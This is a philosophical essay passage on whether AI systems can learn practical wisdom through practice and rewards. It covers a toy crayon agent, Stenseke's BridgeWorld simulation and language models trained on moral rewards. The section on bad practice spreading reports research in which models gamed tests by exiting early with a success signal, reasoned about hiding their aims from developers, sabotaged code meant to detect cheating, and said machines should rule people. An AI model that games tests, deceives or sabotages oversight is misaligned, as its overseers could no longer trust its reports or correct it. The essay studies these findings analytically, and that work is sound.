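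Wisdom also requires much more than a single number. Sharing crayons is a bad idea if the child who asks has been eating them, so the agent needs different estimates for different situations. Each yes-or-no fact that the agent must consider doubles the number of situations. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion salads, and a customer who imagined one every second would need about 34 years to find the best. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a nursery make just as many situations, and an agent that needed ten trials in each, at one trial a second, would take more than three centuries to learn.

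Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, partly because learning is so complex. People face the same complexity, and nobody expects them to be perfect. Both need a way to treat a new situation as similar to old ones. A neural network does this by using the same weights for every case, so a lesson about one child changes how it responds to other children. Experiments are needed to show whether it finds the similarities that matter morally.

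The agent in the nursery also doesn't have to notice when a moral question arises, because its programmer has already decided that a request for a crayon raises one. Berberich and Diepold give the example of a bus ride, which ordinarily raises no moral question until an elderly woman gets on and finds every seat taken. Noticing her in time is harder than deciding to give up a seat. Berberich and Diepold suggest that a machine could learn this attentiveness from thanks and praise, or by observing people who have it.

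### Whose judgement is in the reward?

Someone also had to decide that sharing earns a reward of 1. Berberich and Diepold describe three sources for a moral reward: other people's reactions, reflection on one's own past acts, and the example of morally outstanding people.

Other people's reactions reflect the judgement of whoever is present. Suppose the agent has shared ten times and received kind words each time, which it registers as a reward of 1. Some older children then start to jeer whenever it shares, which it registers as −1. Five jeers are enough to lower its estimate from 0.65 to just below zero, because the rule gives most weight to recent events.

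Reflection would make the agent less dependent on the people around it, because it could criticize itself for refusing to share even when everyone else approved. But it needs a standard for that criticism, and in Berberich and Diepold's account, reflection checks whether the agent achieved the goal it already had. If its goal was to keep its crayons, it would regret giving them away.

Berberich and Diepold put most hope in exemplars. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and estimates which reward function that person is most probably following. The machine then trains on the estimated reward, so nobody has to write down what goodness is. Berberich and Diepold imagine a modern equivalent of Plutarch's moralising biographies of famous Greeks and Romans, assembled by recording many ordinary people as they act in set situations. Each culture could choose its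 exemplars democratically. Berberich and Diepold expect participants to behave better than usual because they know they are being recorded.

A program that learns only from recordings of people's movements has difficulty identifying their motives. Someone who gives up a seat to look good on camera makes the same movements as someone who does it to help an old woman. The program would also have trouble with Kant's shopkeeper, whose fair prices are equally consistent with a concern for fairness and a concern for his reputation. Recordings from a day when he could cheat safely would help to separate the two motives.

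Whichever source designers choose, the moral judgement in the machine's lessons originally comes from people. Berberich and Diepold admit that the main challenge for their proposal is specifying a reward for living well, as opposed to pleasure or mere success. Designers need not see the human origin of the judgement as a weakness, because a child's first lessons also come from people. The objections to the designers' reply all claim, in some form, that the machine's learning resembles the child's only in this respect.

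### Training a dog and raising a child

Some Aristotelians object that what Berberich and Diepold call learning is only training, and that their reward is the kind any dog adapts to. A dog that learns that taking sausages leads to shouting will leave them on the table when someone is in the kitchen but take them when no one is there, so it has not acquired temperance.

Functionalists can reply that parents use the same methods when they praise a three-year-old for sharing and send her to her room for biting, long before she can understand why. In an abstract in the University of Gdańsk's *Phronesis in Theory & Practice* (2025), James Brown describes how such a child might develop further. He uses a psychological theory that arranges motives from least to most autonomous: to gain rewards and escape punishment, to avoid guilt and think well of oneself, because one values the behaviour, and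 because it fits with the rest of who one is. A virtue becomes internal as its motive moves along this scale. In Brown's view, a general idea of the good life helps people value what they do, and they use practical wisdom to settle conflicts between their virtues, so that they can experience themselves as coherent.

On this view, a learner may start by acting for rewards but must move beyond them. Ending the rewards tests whether the crayon agent has done so. With r set to 0, its estimate loses a tenth of its value at each trial, falling from 0.65 to about 0.23 after ten trials. The estimate keeps shrinking towards 0, where the agent has no reason to prefer sharing. Similarly, a child who shares only for gold stars stops sharing when the stars run out.

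Engineers can also switch off the updating rule. The estimate then stays at 0.65, and the agent keeps sharing its crayons forever without any reward. It looks like a child who has outgrown the stars, but it has not moved along Brown's scale. For the same reason, a language model's good conduct after training is weak evidence that it has made a value its own, since its weights would stay fixed whether or not it had. The dog example suggests a better test, which is to look at cases where the reward and the moral reason favour different actions, such as an empty kitchen.

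In the same collection, Christos Kyriacou argues that machines differ from people in autonomous responsiveness to reasons, conceptual understanding, feeling and virtuous intuition, and that these differences hinder them from learning practical wisdom as people do. Some of these capacities may be needed only for the human route to wisdom. But responsiveness to reasons is part of wisdom itself, so a system that lacked it would not be wise however it had learned. Mario De Caro is more hopeful. He divides practical wisdom into moral perception, deliberation, motivation and the regulation of emotion, and thinks the first three could be a strong foundation for artificial wisdom even though AI does not yet have emotions. He mentions recent proposals that AI could learn virtuous behaviour through role-playing games and moral simulations. He himself suggests that designers should model practical wisdom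 instead of many separate virtues, and have the system judge each situation on its details. He concedes that training machines in ethics still faces computational problems.

The comparison with a dog is fair to the crayon agent, and probably generous, since a dog notices a great deal about the people it lives with. But it doesn't count against every system that learns from rewards, because the same reasoning would count against people whose parents taught them right from wrong partly through rewards and punishments.

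### Goals that come from someone else

When r changes sign, the crayon agent pursues selfishness just as competently as it pursued generosity. Aristotle would call this cleverness, not practical wisdom. A critic can therefore say that practice improves the agent's choice of means but doesn't change the ends its designer gave it.

Functionalists will point out that babies don't choose to like sugar or their mother's smile. Evolution supplied those rewards, parents and neighbours supplied many others, and people still develop values of their own. Gogoshin made a similar point about values in general. If getting goals from outside disqualified a learner from wisdom, no human would be wise either.

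People, though, can later use some of the goals they received to correct others. The new teacher may have picked up the idea that poor pupils are lazy from the staffroom, and the habit of hearing people out from her grandmother. Because she listens when the sleepy boy explains that he collects his sister from nursery, she may drop the idea that he is lazy and that poor pupils are. The crayon agent could not do this, because it has only one reward and nothing in it could count as a reason against that reward.

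A machine that learned from all three of Berberich and Diepold's sources might do better. It could find that the exemplars share their crayons even though the older children jeer. Some part of its program would have to determine which source to follow when they conflict, and a critic will ask who wrote that part. But the same question arises about the teacher's respect for her grandmother, because at some point in any upbringing a learner has to use a standard it did not choose.

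Machines do sometimes pursue things their designers never intended. Berberich and Diepold discuss reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect its reward that conflicts with what the developers wanted. The crayon agent might discover that it earns more by sharing one crayon, snatching it back and sharing it again. This is a kind of independence, but it brings the agent no closer to good ends. The objection reasonably demands an ability to revise one's goals for good reasons. Designers could provide more or less of that ability, and an agent could have it even though its original goals came from outside.

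### Having something to lose

Critics may feel that trials like the crayon agent's cannot teach what betrayal or loyalty is, since the learner has nothing to lose. The sister dreaded telling her brother the truth because she might lose him. When the crayon agent refuses a child, a number changes, but nobody stops playing with it, and the next trial begins as if nothing had happened.

Functionalists will ask what having something to lose contributes to learning. If the point is to make a learner attend to its mistakes and avoid repeating them, a large negative reward does that. In one sense the learner even bears the consequences of its mistake, because training changes the weights that make it up. Parents often lower the stakes on purpose, letting children quarrel over crayons so that they will know something about fairness before they face serious disputes, such as one over a will. Grossmann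 and Kross found that adults reason more wisely about their friends' troubles than about their own, so a personal stake can also impair judgement.

Designers could also give the agent's choices more lasting consequences. In a more elaborate nursery, the other children would remember a refusal and keep their own crayons to themselves for the rest of the week. The agent would then learn from a relationship, and the state of that relationship would be the reward, so nobody would need to type in a 1. The agent would also have simple commitments, such as a promise that another agent was counting on.

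But its designers could still restore it, along with the nursery and everyone in it, from a copy saved on Monday. Nothing in the nursery would then show that the refusal had happened. A man who has let his friend down cannot go back to Monday, and that is much of what it means to have to answer for something. Functionalists can reply that irreversibility teaches caution, which a machine could learn in another way. That is a good reply if the question is how to produce careful conduct, but it does not address the view that wisdom requires a life history, because no one has to answer for a past that someone can cancel. A machine that dealt with real people would be in a different position, because resetting it would not undo the harm it had done to them.

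*EudAImonia* emphasises that for Aristotle habituation needs time as well as experience. A computer can run the ten trials in far less than a second. If people need years only because instructive cases come along slowly, a computer doesn't need that time. But keeping a promise to look after someone for ten years would take a computer ten years too.

Whether a negative reward could hurt, and whether it would need to, depends on whether moral experience has to be felt.

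### Storms, sums and flight simulators

The philosopher John Searle observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. On this view, a simulated nursery contains no children and no generosity, and a program that simulates learning there gains no experience.

Some simulations produce the thing they simulate. A computer that simulates a clerk adding up a column of figures really adds them up, and two programs that play draughts on a screen really play draughts. A critic therefore has to say whether simulated practice is more like simulated rain, which wets nothing, or simulated addition. Practice consists of acting, encountering the results and adjusting, and the crayon agent does adjust, because its earlier choices change its later ones.

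A machine can learn from a simulated environment, as a trainee pilot does in a flight simulator. What the pilot learns is useful if the simulator behaves like an aircraft and dangerous if it does not. Berberich and Diepold say that the experience from which a machine learns morality must come from reality itself, "otherwise it is useless". They dismiss philosophers' dilemmas about runaway trolleys because nobody meets such situations and the learner gets no feedback. But they grant that realistic simulations may be the best way to train a machine, because one that learned only in the real world would hardly ever meet an extreme situation, and it would be wrong to create such situations for its benefit. It might also hurt people while it tried out new actions.

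One practical worry is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. A simulated child who has lost a crayon cries because a programmer thought that children do. If real children sometimes go quiet instead, the agent's practice has not prepared it for them. This is a serious limitation, but people have it too, since someone who grew up in one country may give offence in another for months.

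Ferreira argues in *Virtue and Artificial Moral Intelligence* that judging how an action relates to a character trait requires understanding what the action is, and that handling arrays of formal symbols is not enough for this. If a programmer renamed "sharing" as "biting" throughout the crayon agent's code, V would still go from 0 to 0.65 in ten trials, and the agent would work exactly as before. Its learning has so little to do with sharing that it is hard to say it has learned that sharing is good.

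Functionalists answer that a number gets its meaning from what it is connected to, and that nerve cells do not carry labels either. If engineers put the same rule into a robot whose cameras respond to outstretched hands and whose arm passes crayons across a table, then V controls the sharing of crayons, whatever the programmer calls it. The replica of the sister seemed to need some contact with her brother before it could have thoughts about him, and the robot would have that kind of contact with hands and crayons. This partly answers Ferreira's difficulty, but a number that controls sharing is still far from an understanding of why people share.

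*Do others mind?* takes the functionalist side of the more general question and criticises accounts that require moral agents to have internal mental states. Watts (2024), in *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue*, accepts that replicating a performance is enough for some practical purposes, but denies that this captures virtue, which includes thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. He reserves "simulation" for a model of how people manage to be virtuous, rather than one that only gets the same results.

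Watts reports that the parts of morality are rather loosely connected in people. Those who feel terribly guilty about behaving badly often go on behaving badly. Bystanders who believe they would help a person in trouble frequently do not, and a classic study found only a very weak relation between children's truthfulness at home and at school. A machine that faithfully modelled human morality would therefore need to hold values that it sometimes failed to act on. Watts recognises that someone might prefer a machine whose conduct always matched its values, and might regard its virtue as superior to ours. His evidence also makes it harder for anyone who considers most people moral to disqualify machines for being inconsistent.

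### What happens after release

A machine that practised for a year and then stopped for good would still have practised. But people expect a wise person to keep learning, and language models differ from almost everyone they talk to in this respect because developers normally freeze their weights at release. In the nursery example, the agent's V would stay at 0.65 after release, whichever children it met.

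The example of the jeering children suggests one reason for this caution. If an agent kept learning from everyone it met, five bad lessons could undo ten good ones. Networks also tend to lose old abilities when they train only on new material, so developers who want to add a new ability usually have to mix in some of the old material.

Models can still adjust within a task. A model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. If a user tells a chatbot that its condolences sound impersonal, its next attempt may well be warmer. In both cases the model acts, gets a result and adjusts, which is practice in the full sense. But the effects last only while the text stays in the model's context, so the next user gets the same impersonal condolences.

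Saved notes make the effects last longer. Suppose the crayon agent can write "Ben cried when I refused him" in a file that its program shows it every morning. It may be gentler with Ben from then on, although V has not changed and it will treat other children as before. Henry Molaison, by contrast, kept a skill without remembering how he got it. After brain surgery in 1953 he could no longer form lasting memories, yet over three days he became good at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, believing each day that he had never tried it. The agent has a record of what happened with Ben, but it loses whatever skill it shows with him when someone deletes the line.

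A model's memory file resembles a life history in some ways. It can hold promises, past quarrels and a user's bad news from the spring, and the user may feel that someone has been there all along. But the file is less tied to a particular model than it seems. If the company replaces the model overnight, the new one will read in the file that "I" made someone named Ben cry. The old model also had only the file to go on, so it had no more information about Ben and no better claim to be sorry.

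If developers train a system's next version on records of conversations, those conversations do change the weights. The change combines what happened with many users, and it appears only in the new version. A school learns from experience in this way when it rewrites its teacher training after each year's complaints, even if no teacher remembers the pupils who complained. This is practice on a scale no single teacher could match. To have a history of its own as well, a system would have to be permanently changed by what it did to particular people, and remain the one they could complain to.

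## What do machines learn when they act and are rewarded?

The crayon agent is imaginary, but researchers have built systems that act, receive rewards and change as a result. Their experiments concern experience as practice, and none of them tests whether a system feels anything or has a past it is responsible for. They do bear on how far a disposition learned from rewards carries over to situations where nobody gave rewards, which the crayon agent leaves open.

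### A design for virtue

In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) designed a machine that would learn its virtues by using them. Suppose someone has fallen into the sea. One network classifies the situation as a matter of courage and passes it to a second network, which uses the risk to determine whether the agent swims out. A third network classifies the result. A reward function then calculates whether the agent's flourishing has risen or fallen, and a learning rule makes the same choice more or less likely next time.

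Stenseke calls the agent's goal its "eudaimonic type," after *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing. The goal could be winning praise and avoiding blame, or getting food. He calls the learning rule "artificial phronesis" and says that this is a simplification.

Stenseke also distinguishes learning which actions lead to good from learning what is good. An agent with a fixed eudaimonic type can learn only the first. His example of the second is Ewa, who wants fame and fortune until a wise elder convinces her that she is neglecting love and friendship. The elder is wrong by the standards Ewa starts with, and Stenseke finds it puzzling how anyone could use their present values to judge that other values would be better. He is also wary of letting machines change their goals, because the new goals might conflict with ours. His caution is sensible engineering, but a change like Ewa's is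 a large part of what people mean by growing wiser.

The design also has to handle conflicts between virtues. Compassion may favour silence when honesty favours telling a painful truth, as happened to the sister on the evening of the songs. One of Stenseke's solutions is for the agent to follow the stronger virtue. An agent with honesty fixed at 0.6 and compassion at 0.4 will ask the brother about his rent, but it will also tell a dying man that the songs he recorded for his children are poor. Stenseke also suggests training the first network on labelled examples, so that it learns which situations call for which virtue. This would probably work better, though much of the judgement would then come from whoever labelled the examples.

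### A hundred agents and four bridges

Stenseke tested a simple version of the design in 2022, in a simulation called BridgeWorld. A hundred agents live on a central island surrounded by four others, and food grows on only one of the four at a time. Every agent crosses a bridge each day, with a one in ten chance of falling into the water. A fallen agent drowns unless another agent that used the same bridge pulls it out, and a failed rescue kills both. Agents can also starve. When one agent asks another where the food is, the other can tell the truth or lie. It can also help or ignore an agent that calls for help, and share with or refuse one that begs.

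Each agent has three virtues, honesty, courage and generosity, each represented by a number between −1 and 1 that starts at a random value. For courage, −1 is complete cowardice and 1 is complete recklessness. Whenever an agent falls into the water, the program randomly picks a strength for the current, also between −1 and 1. Another agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than that strength. The rescue is certain to succeed if the current's strength is −1 and certain to fail if it is 1.

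From these rules one can work out how much courage is best. If nobody attempts a rescue, one agent dies. If someone tries in a current of strength *s*, both die with probability (1 + *s*)/2, so the expected number of deaths is 1 + *s*. Trying therefore saves lives on average when *s* is below 0 and costs lives when it is above. If every agent has courage *c* and all strengths are equally likely, the expected number of deaths for each fall is

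(1 − c)/2 + (1 + c)²/4.

In BridgeWorld, the expected number of deaths per fall is 1 for a population of cowards (*c* = −1), 1 for a population of reckless heroes (*c* = 1), and 0.75 when *c* is 0. With about ten falls a day, moderate courage saves two or three lives daily compared with either extreme. This result fits Aristotle's view that a virtue lies between two opposite vices.

The agents have no access to the arithmetic. Each time an agent responds to a request, it adjusts a virtue by 0.1 according to one of three rewards. The selfish reward rises when an agent keeps its food or stays out of the water, and falls when it shares or attempts a rescue. The second reward depends on praise and blame from other agents, which praise truth-telling, rescues and gifts. The third combines selfish and selfless aims.

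For comparison, Stenseke ran a population that did not learn. Its virtues could still change over generations, because the program replaced dead agents in every population, usually with a blend of two others and occasionally with a random newcomer. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a "moral exemplar", defined as an agent with the same aim that had achieved it more successfully. Each run lasted 1,000 days, and Stenseke repeated each condition ten times.

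| Reward | Average death score | Average death score with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 | not run |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The score is the number of deaths a day divided by five, so 1.84 means about nine deaths a day and 3.04 about fifteen.

Agents with the hybrid reward did best. Praise and blame helped surprisingly little. The improvement over no learning was less than half a standard deviation of the scores without learning, so it may have been chance. Stenseke thinks the agents trained each other to be reckless, because they praised every rescue, however dangerous, and every gift, even from an agent that would then go hungry. Among the agents that did not learn, the most self-sacrificing tended to die before they could pass on their virtues. In one run without learning, average courage ended at −0.45.

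Copying exemplars made selfish populations much worse. A selfish agent copies whichever agent has been most successfully selfish, so that behavior spreads. In BridgeWorld an exemplar can only show an agent how to pursue its existing goals more successfully, whereas Berberich and Diepold had hoped that exemplars would give a machine good values.

The simulation shows that agents can acquire different dispositions by practising in the same world under different rewards. But the agents never learned that fewer deaths are better. Stenseke used the death rate to compare them, but they had no access to it, since only someone watching the whole population could measure it. He also notes that each request involves exactly one virtue, so conflicts like the sister's cannot arise, and that a low death rate is not evidence of equality or respect. The agents received the same three requests on the thousandth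 day as on the first, so we cannot learn from BridgeWorld how they would act in an unfamiliar situation.

### An officer who takes bribes

A richer game might give an agent more to learn. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposed using role-playing games to train virtues in artificial agents, but did not include an experiment. Its main example is *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer in an invented country. Correct decisions earn a salary, which pays for the officer's family's rent, food and heating. Bribes would help, but the people offering them may be spies. The game seldom presents any of this as a moral problem. The player may process about thirty people before a spy's request tests the officer's loyalty.

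Vishwanath and colleagues think that an agent driven only by the game's reward would be a utilitarian and not virtuous. So they would add a second influence, using a method called affinity-based reinforcement learning. The designer specifies a pattern of behaviour, such as acting honestly 95 per cent of the time and loyally 5 per cent, and training maximises

J = expected reward − λL,

where L measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the pattern and λ sets how much that matters. Charl Maree and Christian Omlin, two of the co-authors, had already used the method to train investment agents. All of them pursued profit, but an agent with a conscientious profile preferred property and one with an extraverted profile preferred shares.

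A small calculation shows what sort of honesty this would produce. Suppose the officer must take or refuse each bribe, a bribe is worth *b*, and the pattern is to refuse 95 per cent of the time. If L is the squared difference between the agent's rate of refusal and 0.95, J is highest when the agent refuses with probability

0.95 − b/(2λ).

With λ at 10, the agent refuses 90 per cent of bribes worth 1 but only 70 per cent of bribes worth 5. A larger λ would make it refuse more often, but it would still take one bribe in twenty, at random, because the pattern allows it.

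Vishwanath and colleagues also suggest letting the pattern depend on the situation, so that the agent might act more bravely for a dying relative than for a sick one. That would be closer to practical wisdom, which includes knowing how much of a virtue a situation requires. But the designer would first have to work out the right amount for each situation, and the agent would only learn to match it. Vishwanath and colleagues accept that the agent would not understand what immigration, a family or compassion is, but say it does not have to. They still count it as an explicit ethical agent because it can learn to be moral from experience, although they expect Moor would call it implicit. But an agent could learn a great deal without being able to process ethical information in the way Moor's definition of an explicit agent requires.

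### Moral rewards for a language model

Language models can discuss immigration and families, but this ability does not reliably make them act well. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested several models in repeated games in which the moral choice often had a lower payoff. Even when the researchers made the moral context explicit, the models often failed to act accordingly, particularly when doing so would reduce their payoff.

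In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi point out that the usual training on people's preferences leaves the values implicit, since developers have to infer them from which answers people picked. To train a model to behave better, they wrote the values into the reward, where anyone can inspect them. They had a small model, Google's Gemma 2 with about two billion weights, play the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

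In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Tennant and colleagues compared several rewards, including the player's own points, a utilitarian reward equal to both players' combined points, and a deontological reward that penalises defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The table shows these three rewards for a round after the partner cooperated, with a penalty of 3.

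| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Own points | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | −3 |

The utilitarian reward is 2 points higher for cooperating, whatever the partner does. The deontological reward is also higher for cooperating here, but if the partner had defected in the previous round, defecting would carry no penalty and both choices would earn 0. Two models, one trained on each reward, might therefore both cooperate for a hundred rounds. An observer would see the difference only after a partner defected, just as we could tell why Kant's shopkeeper is honest only if he had a chance to cheat safely.

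The models learned to play in line with their moral rewards. Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to play selfishly, then switched it to a moral reward, and it unlearned much of its selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games that had different payoffs and were not used in training.

That is more than BridgeWorld can offer, but *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games were too similar to the old one to prove much. A model that had only learned to pick the cooperative option in a table of payoffs would pass most such tests. The paper also criticizes Tennant and colleagues for training the model's choices while ignoring the reasoning behind them, since reasoning is what separates Aristotle's grammarian from his pupil.

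### From number games to other tasks

One way to answer the objection about similarity is to test models on something that looks nothing like a payoff table. In an experiment reported in *Pedagogical Games* (2026), researchers used moral rewards to train language models on purely numerical games with no moral language, then placed the models in interactive environments whose content was unrelated to the games. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent.

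The improvement appeared in models trained by playing repeated public goods games, but not in those trained by playing games of reciprocity in pairs. In a typical public goods game, four players have ten coins each and can put any number into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players. A coin in the pot is worth two coins to the group but only half a coin to the person who gave it, so each player does best by contributing nothing while the others contribute everything.

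This difference may arise because a player can do well in a pairwise game by treating the partner as the partner last treated them, a policy that is useless in an environment with no partner to copy. In a public goods game, a contribution helps several people at once and the player can't rely on any one of them to return it, so a model has more to gain from a general tendency to avoid harming others. This is only a guess, but it fits the example of the first-year teacher, who needed a variety of cases and not just more of the same one. The game's complexity also had to suit the model's ability.

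If the 35 per cent is a proportion of the original harmful actions, about two thirds of them remained even in the best case. Still, the result is hard to explain as a habit of picking one option in a table, because practice with numbers changed how the models acted in settings where the numbers did not appear and nobody had rewarded them for behaving well.

### When bad practice spreads

Bad behaviour can also spread from one kind of task to others, and the evidence for this is more striking. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model selected questions about other things, such as what it would wish for or what a bored person might do. About 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or otherwise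 badly out of line with its earlier behaviour. These included advice to do dangerous things and claims that machines should rule over people. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reported rates as high as about 50 per cent for some newer models.

In the same study, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. That copy did not become broadly malicious, so the flaws alone cannot explain why the earlier copy did. The comparison suggests that the earlier copy changed because supplying the flawed code amounted to deceiving someone.

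These models did not practise in the full sense. They learned to imitate finished examples and got no feedback about what happened to anyone who ran the code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) studied training that came closer to practice. The researchers, mainly at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks whose automatic tests a model could pass by cheating. One trick was to make the program quit before the tests ran, with the signal that normally means success. The researchers had described such tricks to the model beforehand, in documents or instructions, and then rewarded it whenever the tests appeared to pass.

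The model learned to cheat on programming tasks. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on unrelated tests, where it behaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its aims from its developers. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials.

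MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training through conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks that required it to act over many steps. Like the dog that leaves the sausages alone while someone is in the kitchen, the model behaved well mainly in settings that resembled its training.

During training, the researchers added a line to the instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model's broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though it still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases and received the same reward for cheating. The researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

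Renaming "sharing" as "biting" made no difference to the crayon agent, but in this experiment, changing the description without changing the reward greatly changed what the model learned. A theory of machine learning based only on actions and rewards, like some critics' comparisons with animal training, leaves out the important effect of descriptions on what language models learn.

### Does bad practice form a bad character?

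These results resemble Aristotle's claim that bad practice makes people bad, though neither Betley and colleagues nor MacDiarmid and colleagues draws the comparison. Anthropic's own summary of the second study instead compares the model with Edmund in Shakespeare's *King Lear*. Others call Edmund base because of his illegitimate birth, and he goes on to act that way.

The effect of redescribing the act fits Aristotle's account of habit better than it fits a theory in which bodily movements alone form character. What a person practises depends partly on what they think they are doing, which is why Aristotle's first condition for acting justly is that the agent know what he is doing. A locksmith and a burglar may pick the same lock in the same way for thirty years, but only the burglar becomes more of a thief. Someone who bluffs at poker every Friday does not usually become a liar at home,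 because everybody at the table has agreed to the game.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its earlier training on text that cheating goes together with other kinds of bad behaviour, so rewarding the cheating strengthened the other kinds too. If so, the experiment made the model behave more like a kind of character that human writers had already described many times, rather than building a bad character out of bad acts alone, as Aristotle describes. The difference from human learning is one of degree, since a child who steals for the first time has also heard stories about thieves, but a language model has read far more of these stories and has much less experience of acting.

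The change was also easier to undo than one would expect of a settled character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore the good behaviour of a model that had gone wrong in this way. Aristotle thought that an unjust man could not become just merely by wishing to, any more than a sick man could wish himself well. A vice that brief training can remove is broad but not firm. A virtue acquired in the same way may well be no firmer, and that is more worrying for people who rely on these systems.

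### Wisdom or a rewarded disposition?

In the experiments with public goods games and with cheating, training with rewards changed how the models behaved even in settings quite unlike the training, so they had learned something more general than the particular responses that were rewarded. This counts against one version of the complaint that training with rewards is only training, which says that a system can learn only the responses that earned a reward, in the sort of setting where it earned them.

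A general disposition can still be a foolish one. BridgeWorld's agents became generally brave when others praised them for it, and drowned in currents that no sensible agent would have entered. To test whether a system has moral wisdom, an experimenter would have to put it in situations where the disposition that training favoured is no longer right, and check whether the system detects this.

Cooperating can be wrong, even in the story behind the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can either stay silent, which the game calls cooperating, or inform on the other. If the two have beaten up a shopkeeper and an innocent man is about to go to prison for it, they ought to confess. A model trained on both players' combined points would have learned to stay silent, because the innocent man is not a player and earns no points. Companies that agree to keep their prices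 high are also cooperating in this sense, at their customers' expense.

None of these studies reports a test like that. Tennant and colleagues changed the payoffs, and the environments in *Pedagogical Games* changed nearly everything on the surface, but a fall in harmful actions could come from either better judgement or a general reluctance to do harm. The two would lead to different actions where some harm is necessary, as when the sister has to disappoint her brother and a model that was merely gentle would praise the songs, as the niece did.

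The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues comes closest to showing sensitivity to what a situation means, since one sentence of context changed what the model learned from thousands of rewards. But the model did not work out that cheating was harmless in this setting. The researchers told it so, and the sentence might have had the same effect if it had been false. A wise person would sometimes refuse to believe such a claim. If the teacher's colleagues told her every day that shouting at pupils is acceptable in their school, and she had any judgement, she would look at how the pupils react before agreeing.

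## Can a machine take over wisdom from human writing and judgement?

If the teacher's colleagues tell her that shouting is acceptable, she can look at the pupils' faces. She may also remember a memoir by a man who spent his schooldays afraid. A language model in her place would have only the memoirs, though it would have read far more of them than she ever could. Its defenders can therefore accept that it has no life history but argue that it doesn't need one, because it learns from what other people have written about theirs.

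This reply challenges premise 2, that wisdom comes only through experience. The model would owe its wisdom to others' experience, as machine B did after receiving a copy of machine A's weights. But copying weights transfers a whole ability, whereas a book contains only the wisdom its author could put into words. Sparrow denies that anyone could learn ethics from a corpus of text. Philosophers have similarly asked how much people can learn about right and wrong from what others tell them.

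### Being told and understanding why

Someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat may ask a friend whether animals suffer, and believe the answer. It seems odder to ask the friend whether eating meat is wrong and simply take her word for it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure moral testimony". She thinks people can gain knowledge from it, since a reliable friend's verdict is good evidence. But they seldom gain moral understanding, a grasp of why the verdict is true.

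Hills explains this grasp as a set of abilities. Suppose the first-year teacher comes to understand why the detention she gave was a mistake. She judges that it was a mistake because it punished the boy for looking after his sister. In suitable circumstances, she can also do six things.

| Ability | In the teacher's case |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | She sees the point when the head explains it |
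| Explain it in her own words | She can tell a new colleague what went wrong |
| Reach the verdict from the reason | Told that a detention would leave a small girl waiting at nursery, she concludes that it would be wrong |
| Reach a similar verdict from a similar reason | Told that a pupil works nights in her parents' shop, she concludes that punishing her for yawning would be wrong |
| Supply the reason for the verdict | Told only that the detention was wrong, she can say why |
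| Supply the reason in a similar case | Told only that it would be wrong to punish the girl from the shop, she can say why |

A colleague who only says "don't keep that boy in" gives her knowledge but none of these abilities. Hills compares them to swimming, which people rarely learn from an explanation alone, and says acquiring them takes practice. They matter partly because they let a person judge new cases. Hills also thinks an act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who wants to do right, and gives the correct change because somebody told him to, is better than Kant's calculating shopkeeper but still isn't acting for those reasons.

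Several philosophers think this is too harsh on people who trust others. Karen Jones describes Peter, a man committed to opposing sexism who recognises only the most blatant cases. The women around him see the subtle ones, and Jones thinks he should believe them even when he can't follow their reasons. Julia Markovits points out that a patient who takes a medicine because his doctor recommends it acts on a good reason. Hills answers that this makes it hard to say what the doctor has that the patient lacks. Robert Howell worries more about character, because a belief taken on trust may not change a person's feelings or connect with her other beliefs. Hills replies that trusting a good adviser could still be the start of a more complete virtue. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that anybody would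 understand more by ignoring it.

These disputes are about bare verdicts, and a language model's training text contains much more than verdicts. Hills's later paper *Moral testimony* (2019) distinguishes transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation, a way of teaching that gives first-hand knowledge. The sister could transmit the knowledge by telling her daughter that it was a mistake to praise the songs, or propagate it by asking the girl what her uncle will pay the rent with in three months and waiting for her to answer.

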